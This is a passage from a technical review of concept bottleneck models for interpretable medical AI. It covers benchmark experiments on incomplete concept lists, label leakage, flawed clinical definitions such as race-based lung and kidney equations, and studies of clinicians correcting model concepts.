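The standard model was less accurate than the black box at first, but four points more accurate once it was given the true concepts. Its main weakness was knees, which are so small in the 32-pixel pictures that its detector did no better than chance. Correcting at most one concept per robot raised accuracy to 91.8%. This is the favourable case for a concept bottleneck model, because the concept is on the list and a person can see it when the detector misses it.

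The remaining errors come mostly from elbows, which are in the rule but not among the seven "true" concepts. If every combination of body parts is equally common, then under the rule no model that ignores elbows can be right more than about 93% of the time. The model was therefore close to the best accuracy its concepts allow.

With concepts listed from the sample, the standard model stayed about two points below the black box even after every correction. In the test, 40% of the robots had a foot shape that was missing from the training pictures. All six foot concepts are correctly marked "absent" for these robots, so the concepts don't show whether their feet are pointy or flat. The corrected model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. Under the rule, about 77% is the best possible accuracy without knowing the kind of foot, so better detectors or more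 careful corrections would not have helped.

An average can make this problem look small. A calculation like the completeness score, using the corrected accuracy of 85.7%, gives the list a score of about 0.94, but nearly all the loss comes from robots unlike those in the sample. A medical list based on one clinic's patients could fail in the same way. More detailed concepts don't always help. The annotators' list here was more detailed than the true one, and it failed because it named particular shapes without the general property they shared.

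The three more flexible designs could in principle have learned the missing information from the picture, but none of them beat the black box with this list. Skirzyński and colleagues traced a different cause for each:

- CEM's internal values did contain the kind of foot. A simple classifier trained on robots with the new foot shapes could read it from those values 99% of the time. A classifier trained on the familiar shapes managed only 30% to 90%, depending on the run, because CEM stored the information differently for shapes it had never met. Its outcome predictor had the same difficulty.
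- ProbCBM replaces its picture-based values with a standard "present" or "absent" when someone makes a correction. For a concept that its detector can't recognise, such as knees, the two standards are almost identical. The correction therefore removes information from the picture and adds very little.
- ECBM uses one internal description of the picture for both the concepts and the outcome. Learning the incomplete concepts made that description worse. When the researchers retrained it without them, its accuracy before corrections rose by about eight points.

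### Why corrections hurt models with machine-made concepts

Correct information made most of the models less accurate on the machine-made sets. An incomplete list can't fully explain this, because the machine-labelled set has the same 12 concepts as the set listed from the sample. The standard model's accuracy still fell to 53.6% with the machine-labelled set, while it rose to 85.7% with the set listed from the sample.

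To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" each model with its own answers. If a detector already favoured "present", they entered "present". This kept the answer the same, but the software replaced the detector's exact score with a standard high or low value. On the robots that received corrections, this lowered the standard model's accuracy by 5.2 points with the machine-picked words and 7.8 points with the machine-written concepts, exactly as much as the true answers did. With the machine-labelled concepts, the standard model lost 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the true answers. The models had relied on leakage in the exact scores, and any correction removed it. CEM avoided this loss mostly because the program selected only about 5% of its robots for correction.

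The same thing happened with real skin images. On Derm7pt, the dataset based on the seven-point checklist, a model that used clinicians' labels started at 69.0% accuracy and one that used CLIP's labels started at 69.7%. After corrections to up to five of the seven concepts, the model with clinicians' labels rose to 83.8%, while the one with CLIP's labels fell to 60.2%. A developer can run the own-answers test on any model without collecting new labels.

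### Why an equally accurate corrector helped less

Perfect corrections are rare in practice, so the benchmark also includes two fallible correctors. One is a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on each concept. The other is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model from 2025, which was given a sharper, 224-pixel version of each picture and was right about 80% of the time on average. The table gives the standard model's accuracy with the true concepts, which was 84.5% before corrections.

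| Who corrects | Up to one concept | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect corrector | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| Language model, with the expert's answers on knees | 88.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Expert, with the language model's answers on knees | 84.0% | 83.6% | 84.0% |

The language model's errors were concentrated on knees, where it was right only half the time. Knees were also the concept that most often needed correcting, so its better answers on other concepts helped little. Swapping the expert's and the language model's answers on knees alone swapped their results almost exactly, while swapping their answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Across the true concepts and those listed from the sample, the expert recovered 42% of the benefit of perfect corrections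 and the language model recovered 11%.

A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness, which depends on whether it is right about the concepts that the detector gets wrong. A second reader that has difficulty with the same concepts as the detector won't help much, and this could apply to a radiologist as well as to a language model.

The expert's results also got worse with more corrections, falling from 88.6% with one to 86.0% with all of them. Presumably someone who is wrong a fifth of the time does some harm by overruling detectors that were right. Asking a busy doctor about one doubtful concept may be better than having them review the whole list.

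The benchmark is far simpler than medicine, and Skirzyński and colleagues say it is meant for diagnosing models, not ranking them. The size of each effect depends on choices such as leaving out four foot shapes, so the mechanisms should carry over to medicine better than the percentages. Knee X-rays are a real case in which a standard description seems to have left something out.

### What the standard knee grade misses

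Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists judge their X-rays equally severe. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the usual grading system, the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, may overlook something inside the knee. The grade dates from the 1950s, and its developers worked with white British patients.

In 2021, researchers tested these explanations on the same 4,172 patients whose X-rays Koh and colleagues had used. They trained a network on X-rays from 2,877 of the patients to predict each patient's own pain score instead of a radiologist's grade. The results come from the other 1,295.

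On a 100-point scale where lower scores mean more pain, Black patients scored 10.6 points lower than the rest. Among patients with the same standard grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade explained only 9% of it. Among patients with the same severity according to the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network explained 43%. It also explained more of the gaps by income and education:

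| Patients compared | Gap explained by the standard grade | Gap explained by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

The uncertainty is considerable, but the ranges for Black patients (3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network) don't overlap.

The network might have recognised a patient's race from the X-ray and learned that Black patients report more pain. But even among patients of the same race, its predictions tracked pain better than the grade did. This shows that it had learned more than race, but doesn't show how much of the 43% came from the knee. A version trained without any Black patients provides stronger evidence, because it could not have learned that association. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did. Versions trained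 on equally large but diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average.

However, Dartmouth Health, a US hospital network whose researchers studied the same X-ray collection, reports that models could "predict" from a knee X-ray whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. Nothing in a knee should show this, so the images must contain other traces of who the patients are or where they were treated, which is a reason for caution about the pain result. The pain researchers checked for several such traces, including differences between clinics, and did not find that they explained the result. But they could not say which features of the knee their network had used.

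The usual list doesn't seem to fully cover the features the network uses. The standard grade and the other features that radiologists commonly record accounted for only 73% of the variation in the network's predictions. Some of the remainder may be noise or come from combinations of known features that this calculation couldn't capture, and the rest would be signs that nobody has named.

The concept bottleneck model for knees used ten concepts to predict the grade as well as a standard network did. This showed that the concepts were complete for predicting the grade, but it could not reveal anything the grade leaves out. If a sign of pain has no effect on the grade, adding it to the concept set won't help, because the model will learn to give it no weight. A hospital that wants to treat pain would have to change the outcome the model predicts before adding concepts.

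The choice of measure could affect who gets surgery, because doctors are more likely to offer knee replacement to patients with higher grades. In a simulation where surgery was offered to people with both severe pain and severe arthritis, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify under the standard grade, compared with 22% if the network measured severity. Nobody has shown that the additional patients would benefit from an operation. Neither measure explains much about any one person's pain, as the network accounted for 16% of the variation between knees and the grade for 10%. Still, a model built on the grade could give a Black patient in severe pain a low severity score even when all ten concept values are right, and a radiologist would then have no wrong concept value to correct.

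### Side channels and what they cost

When developers suspect that their list is incomplete but can't name what is missing, they can add a side channel, which lets the model use information from the input that the concepts don't cover. *ConceptM3oE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a model that classifies brain tumours from microscope slides, because concepts such as dead tissue and dividing cells may cover only part of what matters. The full model did about as well as models without concepts. With only 50 training cases, it had an F1 score of 66.7 against 56.4, so incomplete concepts can still help a model learn from few cases.

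This model adds the extra information to each concept's internal representation, so a doctor can no longer tell how much a diagnosis depends on the concepts. For example, the doctor may read that dead tissue is probably present, but the numbers the model passes on for that concept also contain other information.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a way to measure the price. They run the model once as usual and once with the side channel replaced by something that doesn't depend on the case, such as its average over the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of cases in which the two answers agree. If switching off the channel changes 400 of 1,000 diagnoses, the score is 60%. (They give a margin of error of two points for this example, but their own formula gives about four.)

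A high score can be misleading when a disease is rare. If 95% of lesions are harmless and the model classifies nearly all of them as harmless with or without the side channel, the two predictions will almost always agree, even though its predictions for melanomas could depend entirely on the side channel. Developers should therefore report the score separately for each diagnosis.

Debot and Marra found that existing models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on their side channels. They recommend adding a penalty during training for any difference between the two answers. A large penalty makes the model rely more on its concepts, and a small one lets it use more outside information. The trade-off is then explicit, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

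*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a simpler method, which randomly switches off the whole side channel during training. The model has to learn to predict outcomes without the channel, and mostly uses it for those that the concepts alone can't predict. A wider channel may improve accuracy but makes predictions depend less on the concepts.

A model may rely heavily on its side channel even when the concept set is complete, so heavy use doesn't prove that a concept is missing. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the answer, but a linear outcome predictor can't express this rule because it can only add up their separate effects. The model then uses the side channel to compensate. As Debot and Marra point out, an outcome predictor that is easier to interpret can therefore make the model rely more on the side channel,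 which nobody can interpret.

Verghese and colleagues found that a side channel can also make partial corrections harmful. In the robot experiments, CEM had access to the missing foot shape but made little use of it. A side channel can likewise carry information about an unfamiliar kind of patient without the model having learned to use it.

For a model already in use, the two answers could be more helpful than a single score. A clinic could show the doctor the diagnosis from the concepts alone next to the full one. The concepts are enough to reach the diagnosis when the two agree, but if they differ, the doctor knows that something outside the concept list changed the result and can review the case.

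Wang, Hou and Chen (2024), in *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis*, try to make the outside information easier to examine. Their model learns several additional concepts alongside the listed ones, each with its own score and a map of the image regions it responds to. It reached an AUC of 0.940 for diagnosis on Derm7pt and 0.846 on SkinCon. The model also gives every concept its own feature extractor, which may account for part of this performance. The additional concepts have no names, so at first they explain no more than any other side channel. But a dermatologist can look at the images that score highest on an additional concept and decide whether those images show a recognisable sign. If they do, the sign can go on the list, where doctors can check and correct it.

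## When the knowledge behind the concepts is wrong

A specialist who adds a sign to the list fills a gap only if the specialist is right about it. The knowledge that goes into a concept model can be mistaken in at least four ways:

- *A false belief about a link.* Developers decide in advance how a concept should affect the outcome, and they choose the wrong direction.
- *A flawed definition.* A formula determines who counts as having the concept, and it is wrong for some people.
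- *A systematic labelling error.* The definition is sound, but the recorded labels depart from it in a consistent way.
- *A misleading association.* A concept really does accompany better outcomes in the data, but only because people who had it received more treatment.

A model can pass an ordinary accuracy test with any of these errors.

### A false belief about a link

The signs in KnoBo's prior and the monotonic constraints in credit models both depend on someone's belief about whether a concept should raise or lower the output. Researchers can rarely be sure that this belief is true. Skirzyński and colleagues wrote the rule in the robot benchmark themselves, so they could impose a belief they knew was false and measure the damage.

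Under that rule, having knees makes a robot less likely to be a Glorp. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a standard concept bottleneck model whose weight on knees could not be negative, so training set the weight to zero. A developer could easily impose this mistaken constraint, because both types of robot can have knees and the detector can't recognise knees anyway.

The constrained model was right on 91.5% of the training cases, compared with 93.0% without the constraint. Many developers would accept that loss for a model that matches their beliefs. On new pictures, the constrained model was more accurate before any corrections because it did not use a concept that its detector could not detect reliably. But when someone corrected all the concepts, the constrained model's accuracy rose by only 1 or 2 points, compared with about 8 points for the unconstrained model.

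The constrained model started higher, which explains part of that difference. If every combination of body parts is equally common, ignoring knees as well as elbows lowers the best possible accuracy from about 93% to about 91%. So with all the other concepts correct, the false belief lowers accuracy by about two points on average.

For some robots, however, the knees decide the answer. A robot with flat feet, three of the five Glorp features and no elbows scores 1.5 without knees and −1.5 with them. Yet if an expert sees the knees and enters "present", the model's output will not change. The medical equivalent would be a doctor correcting the finding that should decide a patient's diagnosis and getting the same diagnosis back.

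Developers can therefore run a simple check by correcting each concept in many cases and seeing whether the output ever changes. They can also refit the outcome predictor to the recorded concept labels without the constraint, which should make the weight on knees negative in the robot task. A belief about fraud patterns, for example, may be true when someone writes it down and later become false. Neither check helps with this unless developers repeat it on recent cases.

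Fixing the links in advance works very well when the rule is certain, but few links between symptoms and diseases are that certain. In a second benchmark, Skirzyński and colleagues' models checked whether a completed Sudoku board was valid, using one concept for each row, column and block. When 30% of the training outcomes were wrong, a model with the correct rule built in lost no accuracy. A model that learned the rule lost about five points, and an ordinary network lost about twenty.

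### A flawed definition

Some medical concepts, such as reduced lung function, depend on a formula. A clinician measures how much air the patient can blow out and compares it with the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For decades, many formulas for the expected amount also included race.

Suppose a Black patient blows out 2.6 litres in one second, and a normal result is at least 80% of the expected amount. If the formula with race expects 3.1 litres, the result is 84% and counts as normal. If a formula without race expects 3.5 litres, the same breath is 74% and counts as reduced. (The volumes are invented for illustration.)

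In 2021 the main European and American societies for lung medicine advised against fixed adjustments for race, and race-neutral equations followed in 2022. Researchers projected in 2024 that the change could alter the breathing-impairment classification of 12.5 million people in the United States. Findings of one broad type of impairment would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Yearly disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans.

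Yet the old and new equations predicted symptoms, new disease and death almost equally well. Their concordance statistics, which are equivalent to AUC for yes-or-no outcomes, differed by at most 0.011. AUC doesn't depend on where the cutoff is, so a developer who compared the two definitions by AUC would see almost no difference.

Following patients over time is more informative. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, a study at one medical centre, tracked people whom the new equation had reclassified. Black patients reclassified from normal to abnormal had a later course similar to that of Black patients classified as abnormal under both equations, and White patients reclassified from abnormal to normal had a course similar to that of White patients classified as normal under both. This supports the new equation, although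 one centre's patients may not be typical.

Kidney medicine has made a similar change, with a less clear-cut result. Doctors usually use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. The standard 2009 equation included race and could overestimate kidney function in Black patients. A 2021 version leaves race out, and a task force of US kidney organisations recommended it for every US laboratory, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*.

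*Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* estimates that disease stage changed for more than 5 million US adults. The share of Black adults with an estimate below 60, a common threshold for kidney disease, rose from 7.1% to 9.9%, while the share among all other adults fell from 7.5% to 5.9%.

Overestimating kidney function could delay a transplant. OPTN, the network that runs the US transplant waiting list, explains in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* that Black candidates could start building up waiting time too late. In 2022 it banned equations that include race, and in January 2023 it began restoring lost time. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a median of 1.7 extra years, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants*.

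The replacement equation also has errors. *When equations disagree* reports that it is more accurate for African American patients but tends to overestimate kidney function in others, which could delay their diagnosis. In that study's cohort, up to 29% of patients no longer met the criteria for kidney disease under the new equation. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* objects that, among patients with an estimate of 75 from the new equation, measured kidney function is quite different in Black patients and in others, whereas with the old equation it was similar.

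Specialists can measure filtration directly, so they can find out how far off each equation is in each group. But they can't use those measurements to decide how to weigh an error in one group against an error in another, or whether a formula should use race at all, which is probably why the argument continues despite good data.

None of this research tested concept-based models, so applying it to them is an inference, but a fairly direct one. If a model has "reduced kidney function" as a concept and its labels come from the 2009 equation, its detector will learn that equation's cutoffs. A clinician who checks the concept with the same equation will find it correct and see no reason to change it. The model could then treat Black patients differently even though race is not in its concept set. Comparing the labels with direct measurements, separately for each group, could reveal this problem,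 which testing the detector against more labels from the same equation would miss.

### A systematic error in the labels

CheXpert is a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. A program searched the radiologists' reports and recorded whether each of 14 conditions was present. Some concept bottleneck models use these records as concept labels.

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, show how such a program can go wrong. In one report, from a Boston hospital whose X-rays went through the same program, the radiologist found nothing to suggest pneumonia in a feverish patient with a history of lymphoma, but the X-ray is labeled "pneumonia" and "lung cancer".

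Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to review 120 X-rays from each collection, 20 for each of six labels. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in both collections. For lung cancer, pneumonia and pneumothorax in CheXpert, agreement was below 40%. The sample gave rare and common conditions equal weight, so these figures don't show the error rate of the whole collection. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the labels. Still, in 64 of 70 disputed CheXpert cases, the original report supported the radiologists, so the program seems to have caused most of the disagreement with the labels.

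A better program would not solve the whole problem, because reports leave things out. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of labels for 500 CheXpert studies. For one set, five radiologists looked at the images and voted on each condition. For the other, another radiologist read only the summary section of each report. The table shows how often the report labels missed a condition that the five radiologists had found.

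| Condition | Cases found from the images | Of these, missed in the report labels |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 151 | 101 |
| Enlarged heart or central chest | 253 | 223 |
| Lung opacity | 264 | 100 |

Average kappa across eight conditions was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how Jain and colleagues treated uncertain labels. A person had read these reports, so the disagreement did not come from a program mishandling negation.

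Much of the disagreement between the report labels and the five radiologists has identifiable causes. Patients in intensive care have many X-rays, and radiologists often mention an enlarged heart only when something has changed. The report labellers also had instructions to mark only the most specific condition, so they left the broader "enlarged heart or central chest" blank when the heart was enlarged. In 65 cases, the report label was instead positive for fluid around the lungs when the five radiologists saw none. The original radiologist had often written that the fluid had "decreased" since an earlier X-ray, which the five did not have.

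A detector trained on labels from radiology reports may learn to detect mainly the enlarged hearts that a radiologist would mention. It would tend to miss enlarged hearts in intensive care, where radiologists may not mention them, and a test on other report labels would count those misses as correct. To find the problem, developers need several specialists to label a sample of the images without using the reports.

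Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much damage wrong labels can do. They flipped concept labels at random in the collection of bird photographs and kept the test labels correct:

| Training labels flipped | Concepts detected correctly | Birds identified correctly | Birds identified correctly after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
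| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

With a fifth of the labels wrong, average concept accuracy fell by only five points, but the model misidentified half the birds. Accuracy fell to 66.5% for about a quarter of the concepts and stayed at 99.0% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all in the less accurate group. Corrections helped less as the errors increased, because the outcome predictor had also learned distorted weights.

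Errors in medical reports are not random, so a hospital can't use these figures to predict what to expect. A consistent error may reduce measured accuracy less, since a detector can learn it as easily as it learns the truth, and that would also make the error harder to notice. Park and colleagues could detect the damage only because they had the original labels to test against.

Consistent errors are at least partly predictable. Jain and colleagues trained a language model to read a report and predict what radiologists would see in the image, with an image model's output as the training target. The language model's labels agreed with the five radiologists better than those from CheXpert's own program did, with an average F1 score 0.14 higher.

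### An association that treatment caused

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a program that learned readable rules from patient records produced a rule linking asthma to a *lower* risk of death.

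Patients with asthma who caught pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used a rule based on this pattern to decide whom to send home would have taken away the treatment that made these patients look safe.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The networks had presumably learned the asthma pattern too, and the researchers knew ways to remove it. But they couldn't find out what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive unusually intensive care and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose to use logistic regression for patients because they could read its weights and change the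 one for asthma.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with records of 14,199 patients. Their model adds up a separate curve for each input, as the explainable boosting machine used on card payments does, and a few curves for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than that of logistic regression (0.843) or a random forest (0.846). Asthma again appeared to protect patients.

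The model's users can repair this by deleting the asthma term, so that the model ignores asthma, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The second option is closer to the truth, but users can't estimate the size of the increase from these records because so few of the patients with asthma went without intensive treatment. Deleting the term may also leave part of the problem in place, since the model may have learned some of the same pattern from wheezing, another of its 46 inputs.

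The asthma example is the best argument for domain knowledge in a model. To catch the problem, someone had to know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia and how hospitals treat patients who have both. They also needed a model with an "asthma" term they could inspect. More records from the same hospitals would only have shown again that asthma patients died less often, and testing on new patients would not have helped, since the model scores higher for predicting that pattern.

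Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care, so its predictions should include the effect of intensive care, whereas a doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs predictions that exclude it.

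Expert inspection can miss errors because people investigate what surprises them. The 2015 model also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, but the original project had not noticed either pattern. An error would be even harder to catch if good treatment halved the apparent danger of a condition without reversing it, because the weight would have the expected sign and a clinician would probably approve it.

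### Deciding whether the model or the expert is wrong

In both the robot experiment and the pneumonia project, the developers would see a learned weight with the opposite sign to the one they expected. In the robot experiment, the data correctly contradicted the developers' belief, whereas in the pneumonia project the clinicians were right and the data were misleading.

Retraining without the constraint shows how strongly the data conflict with the belief, but not which to trust. It would restore the correct weight for knees but also the mistaken one for asthma.

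Developers can get better evidence by asking how the data could have produced the wrong sign. Clinicians had a specific explanation for asthma, which researchers can check by counting how many patients with asthma went to intensive care. The robot example has no such explanation, because nobody treats a robot differently for having knees. If experts can't name a treatment, selection rule or recording habit that would explain the conflict, and the same sign appears at hospitals that work differently, developers have good reason to doubt the experts.

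Outcomes that don't depend on expert opinion also help. Patients' own pain scores revealed a possible gap in the standard knee grade, and later lung function independently supported the race-neutral equations. But death is about as independent of opinion as an outcome can be, and it was still misleading in the pneumonia data. The outcome also has to be unaffected by the treatment that the model will guide. A randomised trial could achieve this, but Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to collect better data.

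Results for separate groups of patients can show where to look for errors in the knowledge behind the concepts. Rafferty and Rajan trained the same type of network on CheXpert and two other public X-ray collections, ChestX-ray14 from the US and PadChest from Spain. The table gives its AUC on patients from the collection it was trained on.

| Collection | Women | Men | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | 65 and over |
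|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.798 | 0.853 | 0.597 | 0.883 | 0.746 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.901 | 0.933 | 0.851 | 0.938 | 0.612 |
| PadChest | 0.913 | 0.958 | 0.682 | 0.966 | 0.824 |

Rafferty and Rajan attribute the gaps mainly to some groups being rare in the training data. This explanation fits the under-40s in PadChest, who make up 6% of its patients, but not its women or its patients over 65. Each of those two groups is a majority, yet women have lower scores than men, and patients over 65 have lower scores than the middle age group.

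Wrong labels could be another reason. Most of the labels in these collections come from programs that processed radiologists' reports, and the network's score for a group depends on them. A low score may mean that the network is worse at reading those patients' X-rays, or that their labels contain more mistakes. A high score doesn't guarantee that the network reads the X-rays correctly either, because it may have learned the same mistakes. Specialists would have to relabel enough X-rays from each group to find out.

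## Whether concept explanations help experts decide

Even a model with correct concepts and reliable detectors is of little use to a doctor who decides no better with it than without it. The last premise of the case for concept-based explanations is that seeing the concepts helps an expert decide. Studies of this premise measure four different outcomes:

- *Liking:* people find the explanation clear, relevant or useful.
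- *Trust:* they believe the model and follow it.
- *Error detection:* they notice when the model is wrong.
- *Accuracy:* their own final decisions are right more often.

Experts can become more accurate with a model's help without getting better at catching its errors. Suppose a doctor is right about 70% of lesions and a model is right about 80%. If the doctor follows the model every time, their accuracy rises to 80%, but they never catch one of its errors. A plain label such as "melanoma" might have the same effect as an explanation. A good study therefore needs one comparison group that works unaided and another that sees only the model's label or score, so that researchers can tell what the explanation added.

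Some evaluations measure only liking. The radiologist who scored XpertXAI's explanations judged how relevant they were, not whether they led to better diagnoses.

### Classifying emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran the largest test of concept bottleneck models as decision aids, with 705 people recruited online. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people sorted photographs of sparrows into two species, using concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Each model had six concepts.

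Each participant classified ten items with one of four levels of support. The model was right about eight of the ten, and participants weren't told whether their own answers were correct. The table shows how often participants were right.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could correct | 83% | 83% |

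For emails, all three kinds of support beat no support, but they did not differ significantly from one another. For sparrows, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no support. That doesn't show that the concepts were better than the label, because the difference between those groups could also have been due to chance. Someone who copied the model would have scored 80% in either study, only three points below the best groups.

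Concept explanations helped most clearly when the model misclassified an email. In those cases, people who could see the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. The concepts don't seem to have made people reject more good advice. Judging from the published averages, both groups were right about 87% of the time when the model was right.

The sparrow study did not find the same result. On birds that the model got wrong, the averages imply that people were right about 69% of the time unaided, 55% with the label and 50% with visible concepts. People who could correct the concepts were right 60% of the time. Rounding could shift the implied figures by several points, and none of the differences was significant. Still, the differences suggest that any kind of support led some people to repeat the model's mistakes.

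### Who corrected the concepts

Participants mostly used corrections as intended. In the email study, they changed 22% of the concepts that the model had detected wrongly and 9% of those it had detected correctly. For sparrows, the figures were 33% and 5%. Still, most of the detector's mistakes stayed in place, even though participants had only six concepts to check. About a third of the people who could make corrections never did (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for sparrows).

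Correcting concepts did not make people more accurate on emails. On sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had changed none. When Bogani and colleagues left out everyone who never made a correction, accuracy in the sparrow group that could correct concepts rose to 86%, significantly better than the label-only group's 79%.

People who bother to make corrections may also look more carefully at the birds, and the label-only group still included its less careful members. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but think it can't explain the whole result, because leaving out the same kind of people made no difference in the email study. That only partly answers the concern, since looking carefully may help more with a bird's markings than with the tone of an email.

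Concepts had little effect on trust, which did not differ significantly overall between the supported groups in either study. However, fewer of the people who made corrections thought the model was better than a human novice. Bogani and colleagues describe this as a possible loss of trust, though some loss may be appropriate when a model is wrong about two items in ten.

They conclude that concept bottleneck models are most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, the concepts are objective and easy to recognise, and people actively use the corrections. The studies can't separate the effects of the first two conditions, because the sparrow task was both less familiar and based on clearer concepts. The email result also fits the second condition poorly, because people resisted the model's errors better when they could see its concepts, even though these were rather vague.

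It is unclear how far these findings apply to specialists. A dermatologist already knows what streaks look like, so they might catch more of a detector's mistakes than someone who has just learned to recognise a striped chest. They may also have less to gain, because they already know more. The design of the sparrow study also favoured the model, because the researchers chose pictures in which every concept was clearly visible. They also excluded 209 of the 551 participants for failing attention checks or repeatedly leaving the browser tab, whereas a busy clinic can't exclude inattentive users.

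### Dermatologists with explanations in their own terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* is the best-known test of concept explanations with specialists. Its model looks for features on a list that a panel of dermatologists had approved, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that indicate melanoma. The explanation names the features, such as "grey patterns", outlines them on the image and shows how certain the model is.

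In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first unaided, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and its explanation. The study could therefore separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the diagnoses alone.

| | Unaided | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
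| Agreement when the model was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The model's diagnosis alone produced nearly all of the improvement. Adding explanations raised accuracy by a further 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance, and 34 clinicians became less accurate while 52 improved. Yet clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% compared with the diagnosis-only phase, and their trust in the model rose by about 18%.

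Clinicians with more experience using dermatoscopes tended to benefit slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely used one did best with the diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when the explanations appeared. Explanations in specialist terms may therefore not help a general practitioner, who may not know the terms well enough to check them.

Even trained clinicians often use different dermatological terms to explain their diagnoses of the same image. The features two clinicians chose overlapped by only 0.28 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical. The model's features overlapped with the clinicians' by 0.27, so it matched them about as poorly as they matched one another.

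A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a more encouraging result. It tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the model's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations. The difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist over the 16 images.

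Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why explanations helped this time. The model was more accurate, the dermatologists did not also have to rate their confidence and trust, and they saw only the explanation in which the model was most confident. In the earlier study, clinicians saw every feature the model predicted, including doubtful ones.

Every dermatologist saw the images first with the model's diagnosis alone and then again with explanations, so some of the gain may come from taking a second look. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, but that research used radiology images, and practice on the task could help even without memory of specific images. Showing half the dermatologists the explanations first would have controlled for order. The study also had no unaided phase, so it can't show how much the model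 helped overall.

### Specialists correcting a model

Neither of these studies tested corrections. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology a concept bottleneck model that used SkinCon's 22 common concepts. Each doctor diagnosed ten photographs of either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. All the doctors could change the model's concept values with sliders, and half also saw heat maps.

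Seven of the 12 doctors made 93 changes in total. Those seven were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the other five. The model alone was right on seven of the ten images, but the study had no group that worked unaided or saw only the model's label, so nobody knows whether the doctors would have done as well by themselves.

The doctors' changes generally left the concept values at least as accurate as before, but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis. These results are much less encouraging than the knee study's, but in that study a program picked the concepts that helped most and always supplied the recorded value. A doctor has to notice a mistake first, and may correct a concept that the outcome predictor gives little weight.

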